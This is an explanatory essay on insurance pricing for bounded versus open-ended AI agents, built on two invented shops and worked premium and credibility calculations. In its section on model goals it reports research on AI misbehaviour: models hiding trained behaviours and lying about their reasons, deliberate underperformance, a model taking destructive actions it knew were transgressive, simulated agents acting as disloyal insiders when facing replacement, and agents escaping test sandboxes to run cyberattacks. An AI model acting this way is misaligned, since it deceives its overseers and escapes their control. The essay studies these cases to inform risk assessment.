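# Whether insurers can price the difference in risk between bounded and open-ended AI agents

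## How a premium is set, and what makes an agent bounded or open-ended

AI agent insurance covers losses that an AI agent causes. An AI agent is a language-model system that takes instructions in ordinary words, forms a plan and acts on it with little or no human oversight. It can send messages, change records or move money. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, sort the losses into two kinds. An agent may damage the business that runs it, for instance by deleting its data, or it may harm someone outside the business, who then sues. The business pays a premium, and the insurer promises to pay for such losses up to a limit. The underwriter is the person or firm that decides whether to insure a risk, at what price and on what terms.

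Businesses vary widely in how much they let their agents do. Some agents are bounded, handling one kind of request within tight permissions, while others are open-ended, with a broad goal, wide access and no set end date. An insurer would struggle to justify a higher premium for open-ended agents, even though charging more seems sensible, because claims are few, models change every few months, and nobody can reliably determine an agent's goals by examining the model's internals.

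### Two agents on the same model

Consider two shops that run agents on the same model. Both shops are invented, and so is every figure about them.

One shop has a refund agent. When a customer asks for money back, the agent reads the order, decides, pays at most $200 and closes the case. The other shop has an operations agent. The shop's manager has told the agent to reduce customer losses and given it lasting access to email, databases and payments. The instruction doesn't specify when the work is done, or whether "losses" means customers who leave or money the shop loses on those who stay.

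The refund agent is a bounded deployment and the operations agent an open-ended one. They differ on five scales.

| Scale | Refund agent | Operations agent |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Settle one refund request | Reduce customer losses, by whatever means seem useful |
| Permissions | Read the order, issue a refund | Email, databases and payments |
| Spending | $200 a refund | No set ceiling |
| Running time | As long as one case takes | Continuous |
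| Stopping condition | The case closes | None, until someone switches it off |

Engineers have drawn up similar lists. *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) defines an agent's contract by its inputs, outputs, permitted skills, resource budget, duration, success criteria and termination conditions. Using up any one budget ends the contract, even if the agent has barely used the others. The paper's opening case shows why spending and stopping should be rated on separate scales. In late 2025 a team ran four research agents, two of which fell into a loop of asking each other for clarification that lasted eleven days and cost $47,000 in model fees. The system had no budget limit, no stop condition and no live monitoring of costs. Agents can cause a loss like this without access to payments or customer records.

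Permissions also differ in how long they last. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) contrasts standing credentials, which a machine keeps even when it isn't using them, with credentials that a system issues for one task and withdraws when the task ends or times out. The operations agent holds standing credentials, so it can move money even when it has no work to do, and so can anyone who has taken control of it.

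An agent can be bounded without a person approving each of its actions. *AI-GRACE* (2026), a framework for deciding how much authority to give an agent, describes a "bounded autonomous" agent as one that carries out a defined class of consequential actions without individual approval and escalates at set boundaries. The refund agent fits that description because no clerk signs off each payment. The job is also realistic, since *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) includes refund disputes among the tasks that suit an agent with a locked-down operating scope. The drawback is that such an agent is far less general-purpose.

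The two deployments differ in degree, and a single ranking does not capture the difference. *Insurance of Agentic AI* (Zhu, 2026) arranges AI systems along a continuum that runs from assistants that only produce text, through copilots that prepare actions for a person to approve, to autonomous digital agents, teams of agents and agents that control physical equipment. Both shops' agents count as autonomous digital agents, because both execute transactions on their own. They differ in how far each goes on the five scales, and a deployment can be tight on some and loose on others. If the first shop lets its refund agent edit customer records, the agent becomes less bounded, though its task, cap and ending stay the same.

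### From expected loss to premium

An underwriter starts from the expected loss, which is the chance of a claim during the policy period multiplied by the average cost of a claim. When there are past claims, actuaries estimate this loss per unit of exposure, a measure of the insured activity. Werner and Modlin's textbook on ratemaking (setting insurance prices) gives the example of 100,000 claims that cost $300 million across 2 million insured units. That is five claims per 100 units, at an average of $3,000 each, so the expected loss is $150 per unit.

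Suppose the refund agent has a 1% chance each year of causing a $200,000 claim. Its expected annual loss is $2,000. If the operations agent has a 3% chance of causing a claim of the same size, its expected annual loss is $6,000.

The premium must also bring in the loading, which pays for expenses, profit, uncertainty and the cost of capital. Say that expenses and profit take 35% of each premium. (Werner and Modlin use the same share in one of their examples, 30% for expenses and 5% for profit.) The remaining 65% has to cover the expected loss, so:

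premium = expected loss ÷ (1 − 0.35)

That gives about $3,080 for the refund agent and $9,230 for the operations agent. The 35% is a share of the premium, not a markup on the expected loss. If an insurer added 35% to the refund agent's expected loss of $2,000, it would charge $2,700 and have only $1,755 left for claims after expenses and profit.

Assuming equal claim sizes simplifies the arithmetic but understates the operations agent's risk. The operations agent could lose $200,000 in one transfer, while the refund agent would have to pay a thousand wrong refunds at the cap to lose that much in refunds alone. Zhu expects autonomy to raise both the frequency and the cost of claims.

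The size of a possible claim matters even when the expected loss stays the same. If the operations agent had a 1% chance of a $600,000 claim, its expected loss would still be $6,000, but the insurer would have to be ready to pay three times as much at once. Trout and colleagues note that more variable losses require much larger capital buffers even at the same expected loss. Some pricing formulas include a separate term for this. *Insurance as AI Risk Infrastructure* (2026), which simulates firms that buy AI cover, adds a load for stress losses to the expected loss and expenses. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) adds a multiple of the average loss in the worst 5% of cases. A flat 35% leaves out such terms. If open-ended agents do produce the larger rare losses, the fair gap between the two premiums is wider than threefold.

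### One price for two risks

Suppose an insurer has a hundred customers of each kind and cannot tell them apart. The average expected loss is $4,000, so each customer pays a premium of about $6,150. Compared with premiums based on their own risk, the refund shops pay twice as much and the operations shops pay about $3,080 less each.

This works only while the mix of customers stays the same. If half the refund shops drop their cover, the insurer collects about $923,000 from the remaining 150 customers. It can spend $600,000 of that on claims but expects claims of $700,000. It must therefore raise the premium to about $7,180, which gives the other refund shops a stronger reason to leave. Once they have all left, the premium is $9,230 and the insurer covers only operations agents. This is adverse selection, in which riskier customers buy more cover because the insurer cannot tell them from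 safer ones.

How fast this happens depends on what else customers can buy. Werner and Modlin give the example of a market of 100,000 people, half of whom cost $130 a year to insure and half $230. One company charges everybody $180, its rival charges each group its own cost, and one customer in ten shops around each year. The flat-rate company loses $250,000 in the first year and raises its price to $185. By the fifth year it charges $197.20, and seven in ten of its customers are from the $230 group. The example assumes that the rival can already tell the groups apart. If no insurer can, a refund shop can avoid overpaying only by going without insurance, and a shop whose clients insist on proof of insurance may stay and overpay.

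Xu and colleagues simulated the same process for agents, with four kinds of customer and a flat price for the product. Low-exposure customers overpaid by $17,000 to $20,000 per episode (one monitored run of a task for one customer), while deployments in financial operations received an implicit subsidy of up to $55,000. As the low-risk customers left, the flat price rose toward the cost of covering the financial deployments. The team had no closed claims from insurers, so they set the size of losses using scenarios based on public incidents. The direction of the results is therefore more reliable than the dollar figures, but it also depends partly on the assumption that overcharged customers leave, and how many real firms would do so is still uncertain.

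The flat price also weakens the incentive for customers who stay to reduce their risk. Suppose the second shop could break its operations agent's work into bounded tasks, and estimates that the lost usefulness would cost it $4,000 a year. With separate premiums, it would save about $6,150 on insurance, so the change would be worth making. With a flat premium, it would save nothing on insurance, so it would leave the agent as it is unless it feared losses that the policy would not cover.

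Moral hazard is a different problem that begins after the sale, when customers take more risk because they have insurance. The first shop might raise its refund cap from $200 to $2,000 halfway through the year, or the second might stop checking the operations agent's payments, since the insurer would bear most of the loss. Basing the premium on what the agent is allowed to do helps limit moral hazard too, provided the insurer finds out when the permissions change.

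### Whether the risks differ, and whether anyone can measure or charge for it

The case for two premiums rests on three claims that people often conflate: that the risks differ, that an insurer can measure the difference, and that it can charge for it. Zhu, for example, calls the degree of autonomy a "first-order rating variable". A rating variable is an observable feature of the customer or system that changes the premium. Zhu argues that the same model poses a modest risk as a supervised drafting tool and a much greater one inside a payment system. This is a good argument that the risks differ, but it doesn't provide the numerical estimate of the difference that an underwriter needs.

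There is little direct evidence. *Bounded Autonomy for Enterprise AI* (2026) describes a test in which an agent with more actions available and fewer checks completed 17 of 25 tasks and made two unsafe changes to data. The constrained version completed 23. The result is encouraging for bounded designs, but the sample is small. If the two unsafe changes occurred in separate tasks, the result is compatible with a true rate of about 1% to 26% of tasks. The test also assigned both versions their tasks, whereas much of the worry about an operations agent concerns the tasks it would choose for itself.

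The refund agent may be less safe than it looks. Trout and colleagues regard agents as inherently general-purpose even when developers try to restrict their actions, so the refund agent's job is only as narrow as the software that enforces its limits. It also reads messages from the public, some of whom will try to trick it, and it may run thousands of times a year. The $200 cap keeps each error small but doesn't make errors rare. A busy bounded agent could well produce more claims in a year than a rarely used open-ended one, though the claims would probably be cheaper.

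Even if the difference in risk is real, insurers may not be able to measure it. Li, writing as an actuary in *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents*, considers the pricing of agents unsettled. Records of what an agent did are often thin, its behaviour is nondeterministic (the same input can lead to different actions), and there are too few past claims to make up for these problems. Xu and colleagues limit their pricing method to agents with a defined role, because agents that create new goals as they go leave no history of comparable runs from which to estimate a loss. In the example of the two shops, an insurer might price the refund agent with some confidence but have no defensible figure for the operations agent, only a strong suspicion that it should be higher.

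Measuring risk also costs money. *Premium Foundations*, a chapter of an open actuarial textbook, gives a formula in which the insurer adds fixed expenses to the expected loss before dividing. If the insurer spends $1,000 a year on inspecting each agent, the refund shop's premium rises from $3,080 to about $4,620, which is still below the flat price of $6,150. If it spends $2,000, the premium is about the same as the flat price, and the shop would do as well with an insurer that doesn't inspect agents.

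Most US states require that insurance rates not be excessive, inadequate, or unfairly discriminatory. Under the Casualty Actuarial Society's *Statement of Principles* (2021), which the society keeps for reference in US-regulated ratemaking, a rate meets this standard if it is an actuarially sound estimate of the expected future costs of the individual risk. Insurers can therefore fairly charge different premiums for bounded and open-ended agents if the premiums reflect different expected costs, which insurers would have to measure.

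Werner and Modlin add that a rating variable should be objectively defined, inexpensive to collect and hard for the customer to manipulate. A good predictor can fail these practical tests. Insurers generally accept that people who drive more have more accidents, yet some have left annual mileage out of their prices because they could not check what drivers told them. The refund agent's $200 cap would do well on these tests because an inspector can look it up, but the breadth of an instruction such as "reduce customer losses" has no obvious unit of measurement.

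Competition also affects the premium. *Premium Foundations* distinguishes the technical price, which an actuary derives from costs, from the price the market will bear. An insurer may calculate a technical price of $9,230 for the operations agent and find a rival selling the same cover for $6,150. It may also charge $15,000 on an underwriter's hunch, or exclude the agent from cover. A higher quote for an open-ended agent therefore doesn't prove that anyone has measured its risk.

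## Choosing what to measure: permissions, tasks and internal goals

An underwriter who wants to charge the two shops different premiums must choose which facts to base the difference on. The five scales are the obvious candidates because they describe what each shop has asked its agent to do and what the agent can do. None of them covers what the model tends to pursue, which could matter more than all five if an agent steps outside its task.

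### Four tests for a rating variable

Actuaries in the United States follow the Actuarial Standards Board's *Actuarial Standard of Practice No. 12* (2005) when they sort customers into classes. A task force was still working on a revision in 2025, according to the board's *2025 Annual Report* (2026).

Under the 2005 standard, a characteristic must be related to expected cost. The actuary can show this with data or expert opinion and doesn't have to prove that the characteristic causes the losses. The actuary may infer the link when it is obvious, as with drivers whose eyesight is badly impaired and uncorrected. As Werner and Modlin also advise, the characteristic should be hard to manipulate and rest on facts an insurer can readily verify. For example, "vision corrected to no better than 20/100" qualifies, but "blindness" is too loosely defined.

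The American Academy of Actuaries' 1980 *Risk Classification Statement of Principles* adds that a characteristic should stay constant over the policy period. If it doesn't, the insurer has to keep reclassifying its customers, which costs money and makes the classes less reliable. A good rating variable is therefore related to loss, verifiable, hard to fake and stable.

### How the five scales perform

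Spending limits are the best measure, because an auditor can look them up and their relation to loss is simple arithmetic. But with only a $200 cap on each case, a refund agent that handles 500 cases a day could still pay out $100,000 daily. If the agent also had a daily limit of $5,000 and staff reviewed the accounts every week, wrong refunds could cost at most $35,000 before anyone had a chance to notice. The underwriter can work out that figure without knowing anything about the model.

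Where the limit is enforced also matters. A model may fail to follow a spending cap in its instructions, whereas a cap in the payment service blocks the payment. Trout and colleagues make a similar distinction between defences against prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in text that an agent will read. Some defences give a guarantee by keeping outside data away from the part of the system that decides what to do. Others try to recognise malicious text, and a creative attacker can get past them. They recommend that underwriters reflect this difference in their prices.

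Permissions are nearly as good a measure. An auditor can export the list of what an agent may read and change, and can safely infer that an agent with no access to payments cannot send one itself. It is harder to decide what to count. The operations agent can email the shop's bookkeeper and ask for a transfer, so its list of permissions understates what it can do. Simply counting permissions would also mislead, because permission to make payments matters more than permission to read ten databases.

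A form that records only whether a deployment obeys a sensible rule about permissions may put the two shops in the same class. Trout and colleagues mention a "rule of two", under which an agent should have at most two of three powers: to process untrusted input, to see private data, and to communicate externally or make important changes. Both shops' agents arguably have all three. The refund agent, for example, reads customers' messages, looks up their orders and pays out money.

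An insurer can easily verify running time from logs, but a company can also easily make runs look short by restarting a continuous agent every hour and passing its notes to the next run. More hours mean more chances for something to go wrong, so running time measures exposure, as miles driven do for cars. To justify a higher rate per hour for long runs, an insurer would need evidence that they are riskier per hour. Trout and colleagues give one reason to expect this, that a model's refusals often weaken over a long exchange, but they don't quantify the effect.

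An inspector can verify a stopping condition when software enforces it. With the refund agent, the inspector can open a test case, close it and confirm that the run ends. The operations agent stops when someone switches it off, so the underwriter would have to judge how quickly the shop's staff would notice a problem. The research agents' eleven-day loop shows that a delay in noticing can matter.

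The task itself is the worst measure. Underwriters can read the instruction but might disagree about how broad it is, and the shop can reword it at no cost. The manager could replace "reduce customer losses" with "review customer accounts" and leave the agent's access and behavior unchanged. The shop could also widen the task after buying cover.

One remedy is to replace the word "open-ended" with facts that someone can check, as the actuarial standard does with "blindness". An insurer could ask whether the configuration lists the kinds of action the agent may take, whether software can detect when the work is finished, and whether the agent can give itself a new job. For the refund agent the answers are yes, yes and no, and for the operations agent they are the opposite. These questions would make the classes clearer, but an insurer would still need to find out whether the answers predict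 claims.

### What underwriters have proposed to ask

Zhu's ranking of AI systems by autonomy puts both shops' agents on the same level, so it is too coarse to distinguish them. Zhu's list of pricing factors is more useful. It covers the authority to start payments, contact outsiders, change production systems, approve or deny important decisions, handle sensitive data, and control physical processes. The refund agent can start payments and decide on refunds, and it sees a little customer data. The operations agent can start much larger payments, email anyone, change databases and read everything in them.

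Zhu would then adjust for controls, such as approval steps, separate credentials and the ability to undo changes. Zhu also points out that ordinary automation, which follows fixed rules and may not count as AI, can create significant operational risk. Part of the second shop's premium would therefore cover a familiar risk, because any software with open access to payments can lose a lot of money.

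The questions in Trout and colleagues' report are closer to a form an underwriter could use. They cover whether the system faces customers, whether it recommends actions or executes them, how much human oversight it has, whether it works alone or with other agents, and how much it transforms its inputs. The list also includes "How open-ended is the use case?" but gives no scale for the answer. Trout and colleagues think some of the most valuable information is about who is in charge of AI risk, what powers they have, what their record is and whether they can explain the agent's main safeguards. The five scales include none of this, though a careless manager could make a refund agent dangerous by giving it the wrong credentials.

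Trout and colleagues warn that customers often answer such questionnaires incorrectly, either by misunderstanding the questions or by misrepresenting the facts. They therefore favour audits and certification, and take fire insurance as a model. The Insurance Services Office, which supplies ratings to US insurers, scores communities from 0 to 105.5 on how well they can fight fires, and property insurers charge less where the score is better. Trout and colleagues envisage a similar composite score for agents. They also note that nuclear insurers vary premiums by up to about 40% based on engineering reports, and that cyber insurers give discounts of up to 25% for excellent security.

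Those percentages come from other kinds of insurance. Neither Zhu nor Trout and colleagues report a measured difference in losses based on autonomy, permissions or open-endedness. Zhu says the work's most important limitation is the lack of mature loss data. Trout and colleagues recommend adjusting premiums for features that correlate with risk, even when their contribution is hard to quantify. This advice is reasonable, but it leaves the underwriter to decide the size of the adjustment.

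Actuarial practice allows that kind of judgement. The Actuarial Standards Board's *Risk Classification (for All Practice Areas)*, a draft revision of the 2005 standard, would let actuaries choose characteristics by professional judgement when they lack clear evidence of a consistent relationship with losses, provided they have a rational explanation for the choice. The American Academy of Actuaries accepts that judgement is sometimes the only way to set a price, for example when insuring people in occupations that did not exist before. An insurer could therefore defend charging more for an agent that can move unlimited sums than for one that can't. Defending a premium three times as high is harder, because the inference supports the direction of the difference but not its size.

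### Why a model's goals are hard to find

The shop's instruction sets the goal, but how the model pursues it depends on dispositions it acquired in training. The operations agent could reduce customer losses by answering complaints faster, hiding the cancellation page or refusing valid refunds. All three are consistent with the manager's instruction and the agent's permissions, so an underwriter who reads both documents still won't know which to expect.

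A model may not even have a definite goal. According to *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025), it is contested what drives language models have, if any. People who know what someone wants can often infer that person's beliefs from their behaviour. With a language model, researchers are often unsure of both the goals and the beliefs, so several explanations fit the same behaviour.

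Asking the model is unreliable, because its explanation may not match the way it decides. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem using 720 small models trained to make yes-or-no decisions by hidden rules. Some were also trained to explain their rule truthfully, others to give a confident false explanation, and the rest had no training in explanation. In one illustration, a model breaks a safety policy when oversight is low, logging is off and the estimated risk is high, but gives the user's lack of authorisation as the reason.

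An AI system then saw ten of a model's decisions and had to predict the others, sometimes with the output of one interpretability tool, which examines a model's internal workings. When the model's own explanations were true, they were at least as useful as the tools. When they were false or missing, the best tools, which trace how strongly each input affects the answer, raised accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points. Several other well-known methods gave no reliable benefit. The rules were simple and depended on at most four facts, so a commercial model with no known rule would probably be harder to predict.

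In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran a test closer to what an insurer would want. They trained 56 versions of an open model to have one of 14 hidden behaviours each, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's interests, and not to confess to it. An AI investigator examined each version and submitted ten guesses. A run counted as a success if any guess was right. The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary conversation alone, and in 58.0% with the best tool, which gives the model many pieces of raw text to continue. Tools that examined the model's internals could help with some versions but did worse overall than the best tools that didn't examine them. On the versions hardest to audit, the average success rate was 22.2%.

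At those rates, a clean audit gives an underwriter only limited reassurance. Suppose one model in ten has a hidden disposition that would cause expensive claims, and that audits never raise false alarms. If an audit detects such dispositions 58% of the time, a clean result lowers the chance that the model has one from 10% to about 4.5%. If it detects them 22% of the time, a clean result lowers the chance only to about 8%. Real audits do raise false alarms, but the benchmark can't be used to measure how often, because every model in it had a hidden behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues used a small model as their investigator and expect that better use of the tools would improve the results. They also warn that behaviours deliberately trained into a model may be easier to find than ones that arise on their own.

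Human auditors have also had mixed results. Sheshadri and colleagues describe one earlier exercise in which three of four teams found a hidden objective, and another in which auditors who could only talk to the models failed to identify those that were deliberately underperforming.

More recent work on catching bad behaviour as it happens is more encouraging. *Telling FIBS* (2026) reports that probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, effectively detect sabotage and catch deception that the model does not put into words. Anthropic used interpretability in its 2026 assessment of its model Mythos 5, which sometimes took reckless or destructive actions in service of a user's goals. The analysis indicated that the model was aware at the time that these actions were transgressive. A shop could use a good detector to halt an agent in the middle of a run, and an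 insurer might give a discount for that. But the detector wouldn't give the underwriter an advance estimate of how much sabotage to expect over the year.

Access is a further obstacle. Trout and colleagues doubt that interpretability will be practical in the near term, even for investigating an insurance claim, because researchers disagree about how reliable the tools are and because using them requires extensive access to the model, which its developer has commercial and security reasons to refuse. The two shops can't grant this access because they only rent the model. Even a good audit would not settle the question for long. *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, a report by the British government's AI Security Institute based on 25 expert interviews, examines how oversight could degrade as models become more capable.

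Even if an insurer overcame these problems and obtained a perfect audit, the audit alone could not justify charging the two shops differently, because both run the same model and would get the same result. The audit would be useful in combination with the other variables. For example, one of the behaviours in *AuditBench* is deferring to users even when they are wrong. In the refund agent, this fault would be expensive because customers would soon learn to insist that their parcels never arrived, although each false claim would cost at most $200. In the operations agent, the same fault might cause no losses for months and then lead the agent to approve a supplier's fraudulent invoice for $80,000.

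### Do insurers need to know?

The argument for requiring knowledge of an agent's goals is that the agent may act outside its assigned task. The five scales describe the task and its limits, so if a model has some other aim, or pursues the right aim by forbidden means, the largest losses will come from actions that the scales leave out. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) recounts 2025 experiments in simulated companies, where models with access to sensitive information sometimes took harmful actions like those of a disloyal insider when their goals conflicted with the company's or they faced replacement. Such simulations show that the behaviour is possible, but not how often it would happen in real shops. Anthropic's finding about Mythos 5 suggests that an agent too determined to reduce customer losses could also cause the damage while pursuing exactly what the manager asked for.

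Insurers have long covered people without directly measuring their internal traits. *Insurance Rating Variables* (2019), from the Casualty Actuarial Society and Insurance Information Institute, explains that knowing each driver's exact skill would help a car insurer a great deal, but measuring it is difficult, subjective and too expensive. Insurers use age and years of experience instead. In 1980, the American Academy of Actuaries listed moral character and psychological characteristics among the things that insurers could not readily determine, but insurance worked anyway. Employees are an even closer comparison to AI agents. Most cyber policies are designed for events such as an employee stealing company data, according to Rooprai and Saini's Reuters article *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026), and insurers sell that cover without knowing which employees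 are dishonest.

The reply is right that an insurer needs to know only the average cost of a class, not what any one customer will do. If deployments like the operations agent cost $6,000 a year on average, the insurer can charge for that without learning why some of them go wrong. But the comparison with drivers and employees depends on three conditions that agents don't clearly meet.

Insurers can use age as a stand-in for skill because they have compared drivers' ages with their accidents over many years. Nobody has done the same for an agent's permissions. For a new car model with no record of its own, actuaries often borrow data from a similar vehicle, such as last year's model from the same manufacturer, according to the Casualty Actuarial Society and Insurance Information Institute. An insurer could do the same with AI models, but newer versions aren't always better behaved. In Anthropic's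 tests, Mythos 5 was slightly behind the earlier Mythos Preview in alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matched what its developer intended.

The reply also depends on behaviour staying stable. A driver who is careful in January is usually still careful in June, but the refund shop's agent may be running on a new model by then, with the same cap and instruction, and the shop may not have chosen the change. The insurer can ask for the model's name and version and rerate the policy when they change, so the version is a verifiable but short-lived proxy for the model's dispositions. Even if the version stays the same, the agent may behave differently in an inspection than at work, since some models can recognise tests.

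The most important condition for the refund agent is that its bounds hold. Rooprai and Saini report that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed in 2026 that their agents had escaped controlled test environments and carried out cyberattacks on companies without direct human instruction, though no damage was reported. Given these cases, an underwriter can't assume there is zero chance that the refund agent's limits will fail. But the cases don't show how large that chance is, because a shop's refund software is a very different setting.

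A small chance can change the price a great deal. Write *q* for the chance that the refund agent's limits fail during the year. Then:

expected loss = (1 − *q*) × loss while the limits hold + *q* × loss if they fail

Suppose the agent's expected loss is $2,000 while its limits hold, as in the earlier example, and that a failure would cost $500,000 on average. If *q* is 0.1%, the expected loss rises to about $2,500. If *q* is 1%, it rises to $6,980, which is more than the operations agent's $6,000. The two agents have the same expected loss when *q* is about 0.8%. A lower premium for the refund agent is therefore justified only if its limits are very reliable, and the underwriter would get more for its money by testing those limits than by trying to identify the model's goals.

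That answer works much less well for the operations agent. It has few limits to test, and its permissions already allow most of the expensive mistakes, so its expected loss depends heavily on how the model behaves. The insurer could still price the agent as it prices drivers, from claims records, if there were enough similar deployments. Without those records, the underwriter would have little evidence of how risky either the model or this kind of deployment is.

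### A rating sheet for the two shops

The sheet below marks an entry "verifiable" if an auditor could check it against settings or records, "declared" if the underwriter must rely largely on what the shop says, and "unknown" if nobody can yet give a reliable answer.

| Entry | Refund agent | Operations agent |
|---|---|---|
| Model and version | Same model as the other shop: verifiable | Same model as the other shop: verifiable |
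| Task | Settle one refund request: verifiable | Reduce customer losses: wording verifiable, intended scope declared |
| Permissions | Read orders, issue refunds: verifiable | Email, databases and payments: verifiable |
| Limit on one payment | $200: verifiable | None: verifiable |
| Limit on total payments | None: verifiable | None: verifiable |
| Running time | One case: verifiable | Continuous: verifiable |
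| Stopping condition | Case closes: verifiable | Someone switches it off: declared |
| Human oversight | No approval of individual refunds: verifiable | Manager checks payments: declared |
| Competence of the person in charge | Declared | Declared |
| What the model tends to pursue | Unknown | Unknown |
| Chance that the limits fail | Unknown | Unknown, but few limits to fail |
| Effect of these entries on expected loss | Unknown | Unknown |

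An auditor can verify the operations agent's permissions, its running time and the absence of any payment limit. An insurer could therefore already justify putting the two shops in different classes. But it can't calculate how much their premiums should differ without the information missing from the last row, which an actuary in most kinds of insurance would fill in from past claims.

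## Pricing from past claims

Actuaries use past claims to set premiums in two steps. Class rating uses the claims of many similar customers to set one premium for the whole group. Experience rating then adjusts a customer's premium based on that customer's own record.

Class rating is the simpler of the two. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 refund agents and 1,000 operations agents for a year. The refund agents cause ten claims and the operations agents cause thirty, and each claim costs $200,000. The insurer divides each class's total cost by 1,000 to get expected losses of $2,000 and $6,000 per agent, which lead to the premiums of $3,080 and $9,230 worked out earlier.

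Customers in the same class still differ, because a rating plan sorts them by only a few facts. One refund shop may check its accounts every evening and another never. *Experience Rating Using Credibility Theory*, a chapter of an open actuarial textbook, gives the usual way of allowing for this:

estimate for one customer = *Z* × the customer's own average + (1 − *Z*) × the class average

*Z* is the credibility of the customer's record, a weight from 0 to 1. In the model that the actuary Hans Bühlmann published in 1967, it depends on the number of years observed, *n*, and a constant, *K*:

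*Z* = *n* ÷ (*n* + *K*)

*K* is the average variance within customers divided by the variance between them. The first measures how much one customer's results vary from year to year by luck, and the second measures how far apart customers' true averages are. A customer's record should get more weight when luck has little effect and the true averages differ widely.

### What one shop's record is worth

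Suppose an insurer hopes to tell the two kinds of shop apart from their claims. Half its customers are refund shops, with a 1% chance of a claim each year, and half are operations shops, with a 3% chance. If a shop can have at most one claim a year, the variance of its results is *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is its chance of a claim. That is 0.0099 for a refund shop and 0.0291 for an operations shop, or 0.0195 on average. The two true rates each lie one percentage point from the 2% mean, so the variance between customers is 0.01², or 0.0001. Dividing 0.0195 by 0.0001 gives a *K* of 195, so one year's record gets a weight of about 0.5%.

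If a shop has no claim in its first year, the insurer's estimate of its claim rate falls from 2% to 1.99%, and its premium falls from $6,150 to about $6,120. A clean year is weak evidence because 97% of operations agents also have one. If the shop has a claim, the estimate rises to 2.5% and the premium to about $7,690. The shop would have to stay insured for 195 years before its own record counted as much as the average.

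An insurer could count refund cases instead of years, which would give it far more observations. A shop that handles 500 cases a day and gets one in 200 wrong makes about 75 mistakes a month, so its error rate soon becomes clear. But the shop would probably bear those small losses itself, and the insurer could learn little from them about the rare failure that leads to a $200,000 claim.

### Separating the two classes

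An insurer that has already sorted its customers can pool the claims in each class, which works much better. By convention, a study should have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, and a 5% chance of reporting one where none exists. With those error rates, a standard approximation gives the data it needs:

policy-years in each class = 7.84 × (sum of the two claim rates) ÷ (difference between them)²

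An insurer needs about 780 policy-years in each class to tell a claim rate of 1% for refund agents from one of 3% for operations agents. If both rates are ten times lower, it needs about 7,800, because it still has to see roughly the same number of claims, about eight from refund agents and 23 from operations agents.

Those 31 claims would confirm that operations agents are riskier, but they would be too few to set the premium precisely. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio between the two claim rates runs from about 1.3 to 6.7, so if the refund agent's premium is $3,080, the operations agent's could be anywhere from $4,100 to $20,700. To estimate the ratio to within about 25%, the insurer would need some 10,300 policy-years in each class.

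The calculations so far assume that every claim costs $200,000. Real claims vary in size, so actuaries need more of them to estimate total losses than to estimate frequency. By a common approximation, they need 1 + CV² times as many, where CV is the standard deviation of claim size divided by its mean. An earlier edition of the credibility chapter has separate standards for the number of claims, their average size and total losses.

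Suppose that 19 in 20 of the operations agents' claims cost $50,000 and the twentieth costs $3.05 million. The average is still $200,000, but the insurer now needs nearly twelve times as many claims. There is also about a 31% chance that none of the 23 claims in the comparison is a large one. The insurer would then estimate the average claim at $50,000 and the operations agent's expected loss at $1,500 a year, which is less than the refund agent's $2,000. An insurer that read the data correctly would therefore charge the riskier shop the lower premium.

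This problem is worse for open-ended agents because their losses have no cap. Insurers therefore need the most claims data for these agents, whose costs also depend most on events that an insurer may not have seen yet.

### How quickly claims go out of date

Bühlmann's formula assumes that a customer's exposure to loss does not change over time. That is rarely true of an agent, because developers replace their leading models every few months. Anthropic unveiled Mythos Preview in April 2026 and had assessed a successor, Mythos 5, by the end of the year. Trout and colleagues estimate that the cycle of development, deployment and learning from use takes about eight months for agents, compared with about ten years for cars.

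Capabilities also change within the policy year. Trout and colleagues report that the length of task a coding agent can complete without human help is doubling roughly every four months, with similar improvement in other kinds of work. At that rate, task length grows eightfold during a one-year policy. This makes little difference to the refund agent, whose job ends with the case, but the operations agent can do much more before anyone checks its work.

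An insurer can allow for change by giving older claims less weight. If a month of experience counts for half as much after four months and a quarter as much after eight, each insured shop can never contribute more than the equivalent of about 5.8 months of current experience, however long the insurer collects data. The table applies this limit to the comparison that needed 780 policy-years, assuming the number of insured shops stays constant.

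| Time for data to lose half its value | Most experience one shop can contribute | Shops needed in each class at any one time |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 5.8 months | 1,630 |
| 8 months | 11.5 months | 820 |
| 12 months | 17.3 months | 540 |
| 24 months | 34.6 months | 270 |

Nobody has measured how long a claim involving an agent takes to lose half its value. The four-month figure is borrowed from the growth in task length, and a claim does not necessarily lose half its value when models can work for twice as long. Trout and colleagues say only that data on agents depreciate in months rather than years. If a new model fails in much the same ways as the old one, the lower rows are closer to the truth.

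A large insurer might well cover 1,630 shops of each kind, so detecting a difference is realistic even in the top row. Estimating the ratio to within 25% would take about 21,000 shops in each class, which is much less realistic while the market is new. Experience rating is the least realistic, because with a four-month half-life, a single shop's record could never get a weight above 0.25%, even if the shop stayed insured for decades.

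Claims that settle slowly become much less useful for pricing before the insurer can use them. Trout and colleagues note that lawsuits often end months or years after the incident. If a claim takes eighteen months to settle, it counts only about 4% as much as a fresh one by the time the insurer knows what it cost.

### Could the ratio outlast the models?

Part of the method might still work if new models changed the level of risk but not the ratio between the classes. Suppose a better model halves both claim rates, from 1% and 3% to 0.5% and 1.5%. The old claims would overstate what either agent will now cost, but the three-to-one ratio would still be correct. The insurer could estimate that ratio from several years of claims, comparing shops only with others on the same model, and use recent claims to set the overall level. With 200 shops in each class, it would have 780 policy-years in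 each after about four years.

The refund agent's cap and the operations agent's access to payments are part of the shops' own software, so they still limit how much can go wrong when the model changes. The difference between the two agents in the size of ordinary losses should therefore change less than the difference in their frequency.

The ratio between the two agents' claim frequencies could easily change because the agents fail for different reasons. Many of the refund agent's losses come from customers who trick it. A new model that is harder to trick might halve the refund agent's claim rate without making the operations agent any less likely to misread its goal, which would raise the ratio from three to six. A model with better judgement about vague instructions might lower the ratio. More capable models may also get around the refund agent's limits more often.

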